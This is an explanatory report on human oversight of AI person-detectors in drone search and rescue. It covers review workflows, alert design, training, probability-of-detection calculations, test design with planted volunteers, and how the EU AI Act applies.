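Searching unaided before seeing the marks would take longer, even though it would produce extra finds. Reviewers needed 25 minutes to search about 50 photographs unaided, and checking roughly 100 marks at five seconds each would bring the total to about 33 minutes. Reviewers took 18.5 minutes when they saw the marks from the start. For 10,000 images at 20 seconds each, the unaided search alone would take more than 55 hours. Searching unaided first is therefore practical for a small area where the missing person is most likely to be, but seldom for a whole survey.

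Reviewing only the marked images is fastest, but recall can't exceed the detector's. Zhou's third type of alarm worked this way. At 90 per cent reliability, it hid about three of the 30 forbidden items in every 100 images, so even a perfect screener could have found only 90 per cent. The students in that group still gave it the highest average trust ratings, although only one of the five ratings clearly differed between the alarms. Zhou left this alarm out of the performance analysis because it was not directly comparable with the other two, so the experiment can't show how many items people missed with it.

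MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, used a compromise between these arrangements. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) reported early results for 80,033 women. In the ordinary procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's alternative, software scored each mammogram for risk, one radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists also saw the software's marks on the riskier images. With this procedure, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the ordinary procedure.

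The software changed how much attention each image received, but a person still looked at all of them. A rescue team could copy this by giving every photograph a quick look and each marked photograph a second, slower one. At five seconds per image, four reviewers would need about three and a quarter hours to get through the survey's 9,500 unmarked images. However, radiologists are trained specialists who see standard views of one part of the body, and five seconds may be too short to search a wooded hillside.

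### How much should an alert explain?

Extra information is useful if it helps the operator tell a person from a rock. In the headset experiment by Warden and colleagues, a picture of the target was safer than an arrow because people could compare it with the object. A rescue display could put an enlarged thermal view of the mark beside the visible-light view and a photograph of the missing person's jacket. Explanations of how the software works are less likely to help the operator decide whether the mark is a person.

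#### Detail in a wilderness search tool

Wang (2023), in *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design*, ran two experiments at Virginia Tech on how much detail a search tool should show. In the first, 25 students used a map of a lost person's likely locations to assign four teams to parts of the search area. The map showed the probabilities as simple rings, shaded areas, a heat map or, in most detail, many possible routes generated by a computer model.

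The students felt they understood the heat map better than the routes, the most detailed of the maps. They also took about a third longer over each decision when they saw the routes. They seemed to need fewer rounds of searching with the routes than with the rings, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

In the second experiment, 38 people with no search and rescue background worked with a simulated drone. It recommended a flying height and labelled objects as clues, irrelevant items or the missing person. The more detailed displays explained how the terrain and the probability map affected the recommended height. Average trust was 5.45 out of 7 with the most detailed display and 4.76 with the least detailed, but participants' search scores and the share of recommendations they followed hardly differed.

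Higher trust is not an improvement in itself. One version of the display adjusted the amount of detail after each trial to build trust. Doing this with a person detector could cause harm, because an operator who has just seen the detector miss someone has good reason to trust it less. The explanations were also about flying height, so they did not help participants decide what an object was. Neither experiment measured how well rescuers performed.

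#### Short alerts and full ones

Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, studied how explicit spoken alerts have to be. In an online study, 114 participants watched 24 changing values, such as battery levels and wind speeds, from four simulated delivery drones and had to click each value that became critical. Before each scene of about 17 seconds, a briefing warned them of some of the problems to come.

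Half of the participants had a voice assistant that named every problem in full, for example "drone 3, battery low", in the order they arose, until it ran out of time to speak. The other half had an assistant that took the briefing into account. It could shorten this to "battery low" when the participant was likely to know which drone it meant, and it used the time saved to announce other problems.

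| | Full alerts | Adapted alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Problems caught, all scenes | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Problems caught when the briefing covered few of them | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| Problems caught when the briefing covered most of them | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Share of unbriefed problems that the assistant announced | 38.3% | 94.1% |

Participants understood most of the shortened messages. They clicked on a correct value after 95.3 per cent of them, compared with 97.9 per cent of the full messages from the same assistant. The adapted assistant also chose different problems and announced them at different times, so Das and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't show that the shorter wording caused the gain. A better choice of what to announce may explain much of it.

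The result suggests that a drone assistant should not tell the crew what they already know, such as the location of a boulder they have checked twice. It does not support leaving out the drone's number when several are flying. Participants caught a smaller share of the problems when a short message could refer to more than one problem, and many of the Swedish professionals in the multi-drone test could not say which drone had raised an alert. Every announcement in the experiment was true, so the experiment can't show how people respond to short messages that are mostly false.

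#### An assistant that describes what it sees

A vision-language model interprets images and text together, so it could describe a mark in words as well as draw a box. Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, tested such an assistant with seven people. Each monitored a simulated drone mission to assess casualties, once with the assistant and once without. The task lasted about five minutes.

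On a scale from 1 to 5, average mental demand fell from 2.29 without the assistant to 1.43 with it. Participants rated their trust in it at 4.64. The trial reported no measure of how often the assistant was right, how many mistakes participants made or whether they noticed its errors.

A trust rating of 4.64 would therefore be reasonable if the assistant was almost always right, but worrying if it described one rock in five as an injured person. Lower mental demand is also ambiguous, because people find a task easier when they stop checking. A description such as "adult lying beside a log" might convince an operator more than a plain box would, without adding anything the operator can verify. Testing this would require a trial that includes wrong descriptions and measures how many of them operators accept.

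### Dividing the work between people

The steering experiments give a good reason to have one person fly and another check alerts, since each job took attention away from the other. The second person could watch the detector's screen, reject obvious rocks, and tell the pilot only about marks that need a closer look. No experiment described here compared such a crew with a pilot working alone.

In interviews in Thailand for *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones*, by Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues, firefighters said they preferred to hear from a dedicated drone pilot, who could interpret and confirm ambiguous alerts, rather than directly from the software. In field trials, firefighters found light signals from a drone easy to understand, while spoken messages often added to their overload. The paper reports these preferences but gives no figures on missed people or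 wasted checks.

The arrangement they describe also leaves one person to both fly and interpret. If a crew has a third member, that person could take over the detector's screen.

An extra person can also help by watching the video without the detector's marks while a colleague handles the alerts. They may then notice someone the detector has missed. If both watch the same marked screen, the boxes may draw their attention to the same places.

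#### Two independent reviewers

Two reviewers who check the same photographs without seeing each other's marks should together find more people than one reviewer would. If each finds 66 per cent of people, as in Herzegovina, and their misses are unrelated, together they find 88 per cent. But some people are hard for everyone to see, which reduces the benefit of a second reviewer. If half of the people each have a 95 per cent chance of being found by any one reviewer, and the other half a 37 per cent chance, one reviewer still finds 66 per cent on average, but two find only 80 per cent.

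This gain comes with few wasted checks. On the Herzegovina images, two unaided reviewers would make at most about 36 wrong marks between them, compared with the detector's 370. Using two reviewers doubles the reviewing time, however. The gain also depends on checking marks that only one reviewer made. If both have to mark the same spot before it is checked, they will find fewer people than either would alone.

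#### Rest breaks

Reviewers who tire at the same time may overlook the same images, so it may help if one of them works through the set backwards. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested this in a trial of about 1.2 million women in England's breast screening programme, where two readers examine each batch of mammograms. The readers detected cancer in 0.88 per cent of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87 per cent when they worked in the same order.

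The batches averaged only about 32 women, so the trial provides little evidence about fatigue in someone who has been looking at hillsides for hours. Under European Union aviation rules, people screening cabin baggage by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least ten minutes away from them. Three people on that schedule can keep two screens continuously staffed.

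Breaks are a sensible precaution, particularly for whoever watches live video, because that person can only check what they missed by replaying the recording. During a break, someone else has to take over or the aircraft has to wait. None of the studies described here has tested a break schedule with rescue reviewers, and a rule for baggage screeners is not evidence that 20 minutes is right for a search.

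#### Training with a detector that fails

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) studied whether people check software more carefully after they have seen it fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, 24 participants operated a simulated process-control system with a program that diagnosed faults. Some saw wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only warned that the program could be wrong. Those who had seen the failures later checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis, but they still did not always check enough.

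Letting trainees see the errors is therefore better than just warning them in a briefing. But the experiment concerned wrong advice, whereas rescue reviewers mainly need practice with what the detector misses, because they seldom discover these misses in a real search. Training should include exercise photographs in which the detector has drawn no box around a visible person or rucksack. Trainees should search the photographs first and then learn what they overlooked.

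Detector failures should also be about as common in training as they are in the field. If there are too few, trainees will learn to trust the detector too much, and too many could make them spend time on open, empty ground where it works well. A team could show the detector's results separately for pasture, woodland and snow, so that trainees learn where a lack of alerts is weak evidence that no one is there. No one has yet tested whether rescuers trained this way miss fewer people.

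## How can a rescue service tell whether its oversight works?

A rescue service can test its oversight by hiding volunteers in the terrain, or mixing photographs of them into a survey, and counting how many the operator and the detector find together. Real searches rarely provide that count, because a team that overlooks someone usually never finds out. Until a service runs such a test, the probability of detection (POD) on its search map is partly a guess, and an overestimate can lead teams to search away from the missing person.

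### How recall becomes POD

If reviewers open only the marked images, their chance of finding a person who is visible in the imagery is the detector's recall, r, times the chance that they accept a correct alert, a. Manzini and Murphy's detector had a recall of 0.84 on HERIDAL. If reviewers accept 90 per cent of its correct alerts, the joint POD is 0.84 × 0.90, or about 0.76.

The POD for the area is lower still, because the camera doesn't record everyone. If trees and rocks hide one person in five, the POD is 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.60. The team would then miss about four people in ten, even though it might be satisfied with each figure separately.

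If a person and a detector both search every image independently, they fail only when both miss. With h as the share of people the reviewer finds unaided:

joint POD = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − h)

With the 66 per cent that unaided reviewers found in Herzegovina, the formula gives 1 − 0.16 × 0.34, or 0.95. It assumes that someone accepts every correct mark. If reviewers accept only 90 per cent of them, the result is 0.92.

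Even that is probably too high, because people and detectors have trouble with some of the same images. Suppose half of the missing people lie in the open and half under branches, with these invented miss rates:

| | In the open | Under branches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses the person | 2% | 30% | 16% |
| Reviewer misses the person | 5% | 63% | 34% |
| Both miss the person | 0.1% | 18.9% | 9.5% |

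The true joint miss rate is 9.5 per cent, whereas multiplying the two average miss rates gives 5.4 per cent. The difference is the covariance of the two miss rates, which is positive whenever the people who are hard for the detector to find are also hard for the reviewer to find. In the extreme case, the reviewer misses everyone the detector misses, and the joint POD stays at 0.84 however long the reviewer searches.

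The overlap could also be small. The man in the open field in Herzegovina was easy for the detector and hard for people. A service can't work out the overlap from two separate recall figures, so it has to test the operator and the detector on the same images.

### What an overstated POD does to the search plan

Norwegian planners use a map that Nilsen calls the bike wheel model to decide where to search. It is based on a database of more than 50,000 incidents. The hub extends from the person's last known position to the distance within which searchers found 25 per cent of comparable missing people. The rim is at the 75 per cent distance, and paths and streams form the spokes. Teams aim for a high POD in the hub before they widen the search, so they need to know when they have searched it well enough to move on.

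Bayes' rule gives the chance that the person is still in an area after an empty search. If p is the chance beforehand and d is the POD:

new chance = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose one area has a 40 per cent chance of containing the missing person and four others have 15 per cent each. A drone searches the first area and finds nobody. The planner credits the search with a probability of detection (POD) of 0.9, but the true value is 0.6.

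| | Before the search | After, with a POD of 0.9 | After, with a POD of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched area | 40% | 6% | 21% |
| Each of the other areas | 15% | 23% | 20% |

With the overstated POD, the searched area drops from the most likely to contain the person to the least likely. If the planner searches the most likely areas first and each takes half a day, nobody returns to it for two days. With the true POD, it is still the most likely area by a small margin.

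The planner shouldn't necessarily repeat the same flight, though. Suppose the POD of 0.6 is an average of 0.95 for open ground and 0.25 for woodland, and the person was equally likely to be in either. If the person is in the area and the first flight missed them, there is a 94 per cent chance that they are in the woodland, and a second identical flight would have a POD of only 0.29. The planner would do better to send the drone to a new area and a ground team or dog into the wood.

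A service should therefore record POD separately for open ground and forest. Nilsen recommends one or two passes over fairly open ground and two to four, from different directions, over medium to dense vegetation. With a single figure for the whole area, the planner could not tell which part needs the extra passes.

Understating POD is a mistake too. If the search had a POD of 0.9 but the planner enters 0.6, teams may spend another half-day on ground that is almost certainly empty.

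### Testing with hidden volunteers and planted photographs

The Norwegian field trial is a good model for an outdoor test. Nilsen and colleagues moved the volunteers between flights by the same crew, so the crew could not rely on memory. The volunteers' distinctive clothes let an official confirm who had been found. Afterwards, the researchers replayed the flights in a three-dimensional terrain model.

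The replay is particularly useful for testing oversight. If a crew overlooks a volunteer, the replay can help establish whether the camera pointed at the right spot. The recording can then show whether the volunteer was visible and whether the detector marked them. The remedy depends on what went wrong. If the volunteer was hidden from the camera, the service needs a different flight path, whereas an operator who dismissed a correct mark may need a better display or more time.

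To test its own crews, a service would have to make the task harder. Most test flights should have one volunteer or none, and the volunteers should wear muddy or dull clothes.

Testing with photographs is cheaper and puts more images in front of each reviewer. It could work as follows:

1. The organisers photograph volunteers in local terrain and in different seasons. Some lie under branches, and some are at the edges of the picture. The edges matter because an eye-tracking study that Nilsen cites found that untrained drone pilots looked mostly at the upper centre of the screen.
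2. They run the detector at its usual threshold and sort the photographs into those where it marks the volunteer and those where it doesn't.
3. They mix some of each into a survey of similar ground where nobody is missing, and keep the false alerts that the detector raises there.
4. Reviewers get the usual briefing, screen and time limit, but they don't know how many volunteers there are.
5. Other reviewers search the same photographs without the detector's marks.

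Step 3 gives a realistic number of false alerts without anyone inventing them. But a detector with a recall of 84 per cent misses only about five volunteers in 30, too few to show how well reviewers search unmarked images. The organisers can plant equal numbers of marked and unmarked volunteers, then correct the results for the higher share of unmarked ones.

Suppose reviewers find 27 of 30 marked volunteers and 6 of 30 unmarked ones. The average, 33 out of 60, is 55 per cent, which is too low because the detector missed half the volunteers in the test. Weighting the two results by how often each case occurs gives 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.20, or 79 per cent.

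With the correction, reviewers may notice that the detector misses half of the volunteers and search unmarked images harder than they would in a real search. Spreading the volunteers over many sessions and withholding the answers until the end makes this less likely.

Making the volunteers realistically rare also takes a lot of reviewing time. With one volunteer in every 500 photographs and 20 seconds per photograph, a test with 60 volunteers takes 167 hours. Even that prevalence is ten times that in the earlier 10,000-image survey, so reviewers may do better in the test than in a search.

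### What to record and how to score it

The service needs a record for every image in the test, because a log of accepted and rejected alerts leaves out the images without alerts.

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Where the volunteer is and how much of them is visible | Whether anyone could have found them |
| The detector's score, the threshold and whether a mark appeared | The detector's recall and false-alert rate |
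| Whether the reviewer opened the image, for how long, and whether they zoomed in | Whether a miss came from not looking or from misjudging |
| The exact spot the reviewer reported | Whether they found the volunteer or a rock in the same picture |
| Time since the last break and number of alerts so far | Whether performance declines during a shift |

The spot a reviewer reports matters. If they report a rock in a photograph that also contains a volunteer, they haven't found the volunteer, and the answer should count as a miss.

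Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to study oversight, with an error by the AI system as the signal. They argue that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both the overseer's sensitivity to errors and their readiness to report them.

Rescue services should score the detector's false alerts and missed people separately. In the 10,000-image survey, nearly all of the detector's errors were false alerts. A reviewer who rejected every alert without looking at it and reported nothing would correct more than 99.9 per cent of the errors but never find anyone.

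It is safer to treat the person in the image as the signal and to score marked and unmarked images separately. The table shows invented results for 100 images with a volunteer and 2,000 without, with d' (sensitivity) and c (the criterion) calculated using the formulas given at the start.

| | Volunteers reported | Empty images reported | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 84 of 100 | 100 of 2,000 | 2.64 | 0.33 |
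| Reviewer alone | 66 of 100 | 20 of 2,000 | 2.74 | 0.96 |
| Reviewer with detector, all images | 79 of 100 | 20 of 2,000 | 3.13 | 0.76 |
| Reviewer with detector, marked images | 76 of 84 | 10 of 100 | 2.59 | −0.01 |
| Reviewer with detector, unmarked images | 3 of 16 | 10 of 1,900 | 1.67 | 1.72 |

Together, the reviewer and detector had a hit rate of 0.79 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01. The z values are 0.81 and −2.33, which gives a d' of about 3.13, higher than either achieved alone. The detector helped the reviewer find 13 more volunteers with no extra false reports. But the pair found five fewer volunteers than the detector had marked, because the reviewer dismissed eight of its correct marks and found only three volunteers it had not marked.

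The poor result in the last row doesn't prove that the reviewer relied too much on the detector, because the 16 volunteers the detector missed may be hard for anyone to see. A fair test would compare the reviewer with others who searched the same 16 photographs without marks. If they found seven volunteers, the detector's presence probably caused the reviewer to miss about four. If they found three, as the reviewer did, the images explain the poor result.

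If a reviewer makes no false reports, or finds everyone, one of the z values is infinite. A common solution is to add 0.5 to each count of reports and 1 to each total, so that 30 out of 30 becomes 30.5 out of 31. The measures also depend on the assumption of equal spread, which Stanislaw and Todorov thought doubtful, so a service should always publish the counts as well.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails. In error detection, the person recognises the system's mistakes and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person and the system can do better together than either does alone. The person and system in the invented example achieve synergy in d' but not in the number of people found.

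A rescue service should judge its oversight first by the number of people found. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly requires a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. In a search, the harm that matters most is a missed person. False reports come second, although 20 of them could occupy a drone crew for an afternoon. Sensitivity (d') helps explain the results, but a higher d' does not make up for finding fewer people.

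### How many volunteers are enough?

If reviewers find all 30 planted volunteers, their true miss rate could still be about 10 per cent. A reviewer who misses one person in ten has a 4 per cent chance (0.9³⁰) of finding all 30, so a perfect score isn't strong enough evidence to rule out that rate. When reviewers miss no one, the highest plausible miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of volunteers. They would need to find all of about 300 volunteers to show that their miss rate is probably below 1 per cent.

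Results for small groups within the test are even less certain. If only five of the 30 volunteers had no mark and the reviewer found all five, the miss rate for unmarked people could still be as high as 45 per cent. This is another reason to plant extra photographs that the detector gets wrong.

Comparing two ways of working takes even larger numbers. A service would need about 930 attempts to find a volunteer under each arrangement to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a difference as small as the one in Herzegovina (66 per cent without marks, 72 per cent with them). Thirty reviewers looking for 31 volunteers each would provide about that many attempts, but the results would be less informative than those from 930 independent attempts, because some reviewers are consistently better than others and some volunteers are harder for everyone to find.

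Few volunteer teams could run such a trial alone, but several could share a set of photographs and combine their results if they used the same detector and threshold. A small team's own test can still be useful. If its reviewers find only 12 of 30 volunteers, the team can rule out a POD of 0.9 without more data.

### Test images during ordinary work

Airports test baggage screeners on the job through threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons and other forbidden items into the X-ray images of real bags. The screener responds as usual and then learns that the item was a test. Over months, supervisors can collect many results for each screener, and the screener gets feedback on misses that would otherwise go unnoticed.

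The method has limits even at airports. Screeners may learn to recognise the stored pictures or notice that an item doesn't fit naturally into the bag. Test items also appear more often than real weapons, so the results may overstate how well screeners detect real ones. Seeing targets more often might help keep screeners alert, though.

If a rescue service makes a test image by pasting a volunteer into a photograph, the volunteer may have the wrong shadow, or the wrong brightness on a thermal image. Inserting a whole photograph of a volunteer avoids this, but its light and vegetation have to match the rest of the survey. The software also has to run the detector on each test image, or the reviewer could learn that the detector always or never marks test images.

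The greatest danger is that someone acts on a test image during a real search. The software would have to tell the reviewer that the image is a test as soon as they report or dismiss it, before anyone can send its coordinates to a team. A reviewer who briefly believes they have found a missing child may still be upset. It seems wiser to begin with exercises and old surveys, where nobody is waiting for help.

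Real searches can also provide a few test cases, when someone later finds the person in a place the drone had photographed. If the person is visible in the images, the service has a documented miss and can check whether the detector marked the person. These cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and they leave out people who are never found, but they come from the conditions that tests try to imitate.

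### What does the EU AI Act require?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, would cover a search in Italy or Poland, but not one in Britain, Japan or Australia. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

As Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) summarise it in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, overseers should understand what the system can and cannot do, be able to override or stop it, and remain aware of their tendency towards automation bias, the Act's term for relying too much on a system's output.

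Knowing that the system can be wrong is a weak safeguard, since the students in the headset experiment knew that the cues might be wrong and still accepted most of the wrong arrows. A rescue service would also have to explain that people can trust the absence of a box too much. Otherwise, a volunteer might think the warning applies only to the boxes.

Langer and colleagues compare two ways to check whether an organisation complies. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button, or researchers can test whether overseers detect and correct the system's errors. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can pass one without effective oversight. For example, a rescue service could pass every item while its reviewers find only one in five of the people the detector misses. Tests provide real evidence but need money and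 expertise, and it is unclear how often to repeat them.

#### Is a person detector high-risk?

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and point 5(d) includes systems for dispatching emergency services or deciding which calls for help come first. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) state that these services may include search and rescue organisations.

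The closest example in the draft is a system that uses data from drones, robots and other sensors to show rescuers the location and body temperature of casualties. The Commission considers that it falls under point 5(d) but is exempt from the high-risk rules, because it only organises factual information and does not decide who should get help first. Under the draft, a wildfire system that gives clear recommendations on where to send staff is high-risk, even though people still make the decision.

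A detector that draws boxes for an operator to check is more like the exempt system. If it also ranked the sightings and recommended which team to send where, it would resemble the wildfire system. The comparison is not exact, because a box with a score of 0.4 is a guess about what an object is, whereas the Commission's example involves existing facts.

Detectors used as filters are harder to classify. In another of the draft's examples, the exemption depends on human analysts and a commander evaluating and confirming the system's output. But when a detector discards 9,500 of 10,000 images, nobody evaluates those it discarded. There is a good argument that such a filter influences the search more than a preparatory tool should, although a court might not agree.

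Police involvement does not automatically make the detector high-risk. Annex III has a separate list for law enforcement, but the draft limits it to systems that authorities use for their law-enforcement functions, which would not normally include looking for a lost hiker. AI can also be high-risk under the Act if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, so the classification of a detector built into a drone may depend on the product rules and on the purpose its provider declares.

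The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not final. They state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority.

#### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules.

| System | Date |
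|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including emergency dispatch | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. If a fire service's detector counted as high-risk and had been in use since 2026, it would therefore have until August 2030 to comply, unless a significant redesign brought the date forward.

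According to the amendment's recitals, organisations that use AI should take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate it on their behalf, which could include volunteers at a rescue base. This duty applies whether or not a system is on the high-risk list, and it replaces a stricter duty to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Practice with photographs that the detector gets wrong would be a sensible way to fulfil the new duty.

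### Who answers for a missed person?

The AI Act sets duties for the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them, but it does not decide whether a reviewer, a rescue service or a software company is liable to the family of someone they missed. That depends largely on national law and the facts of the case, so even an exempt detector could feature in a claim or an inquiry.

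Command of the search is easier to establish. Nilsen explains that in Norway the Joint Rescue Coordination Centre leads all search and rescue operations and delegates local authority to the police district, which manages the drones and other resources. The centre issues guidelines for searches with several aircraft, but according to Nilsen and colleagues, these mainly concern keeping the aircraft safely apart and do not explain how best to combine their search abilities. Following them therefore does not show that a crew is searching the images well.

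Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. A squinter who receives only the images the detector marked is in this position, and it would be unfair to blame them for missing someone in an image they never saw. The important decision was to use the detector as a filter, and whoever made it should be able to explain why.

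Gaube and colleagues also argue that organisations must assign oversight explicitly, and that it can involve several people at different levels. In a rescue service, each person could be responsible for a decision they control. The operator might judge individual alerts, while the search manager decides which images people will open. A technical officer could set the threshold and compare the detector's results across searches, including after each software update.

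The search record should name who made these decisions and give the threshold, the number of images people opened and the basis for the POD. An entry such as "10,000 images, 502 marked and reviewed, 9,498 unopened, POD 60 per cent from last year's test in similar woodland" is more useful than "Searched by drone, POD 90 per cent". If the search starts again a week later, the new manager can see from the fuller entry that nobody has looked at most of the images.
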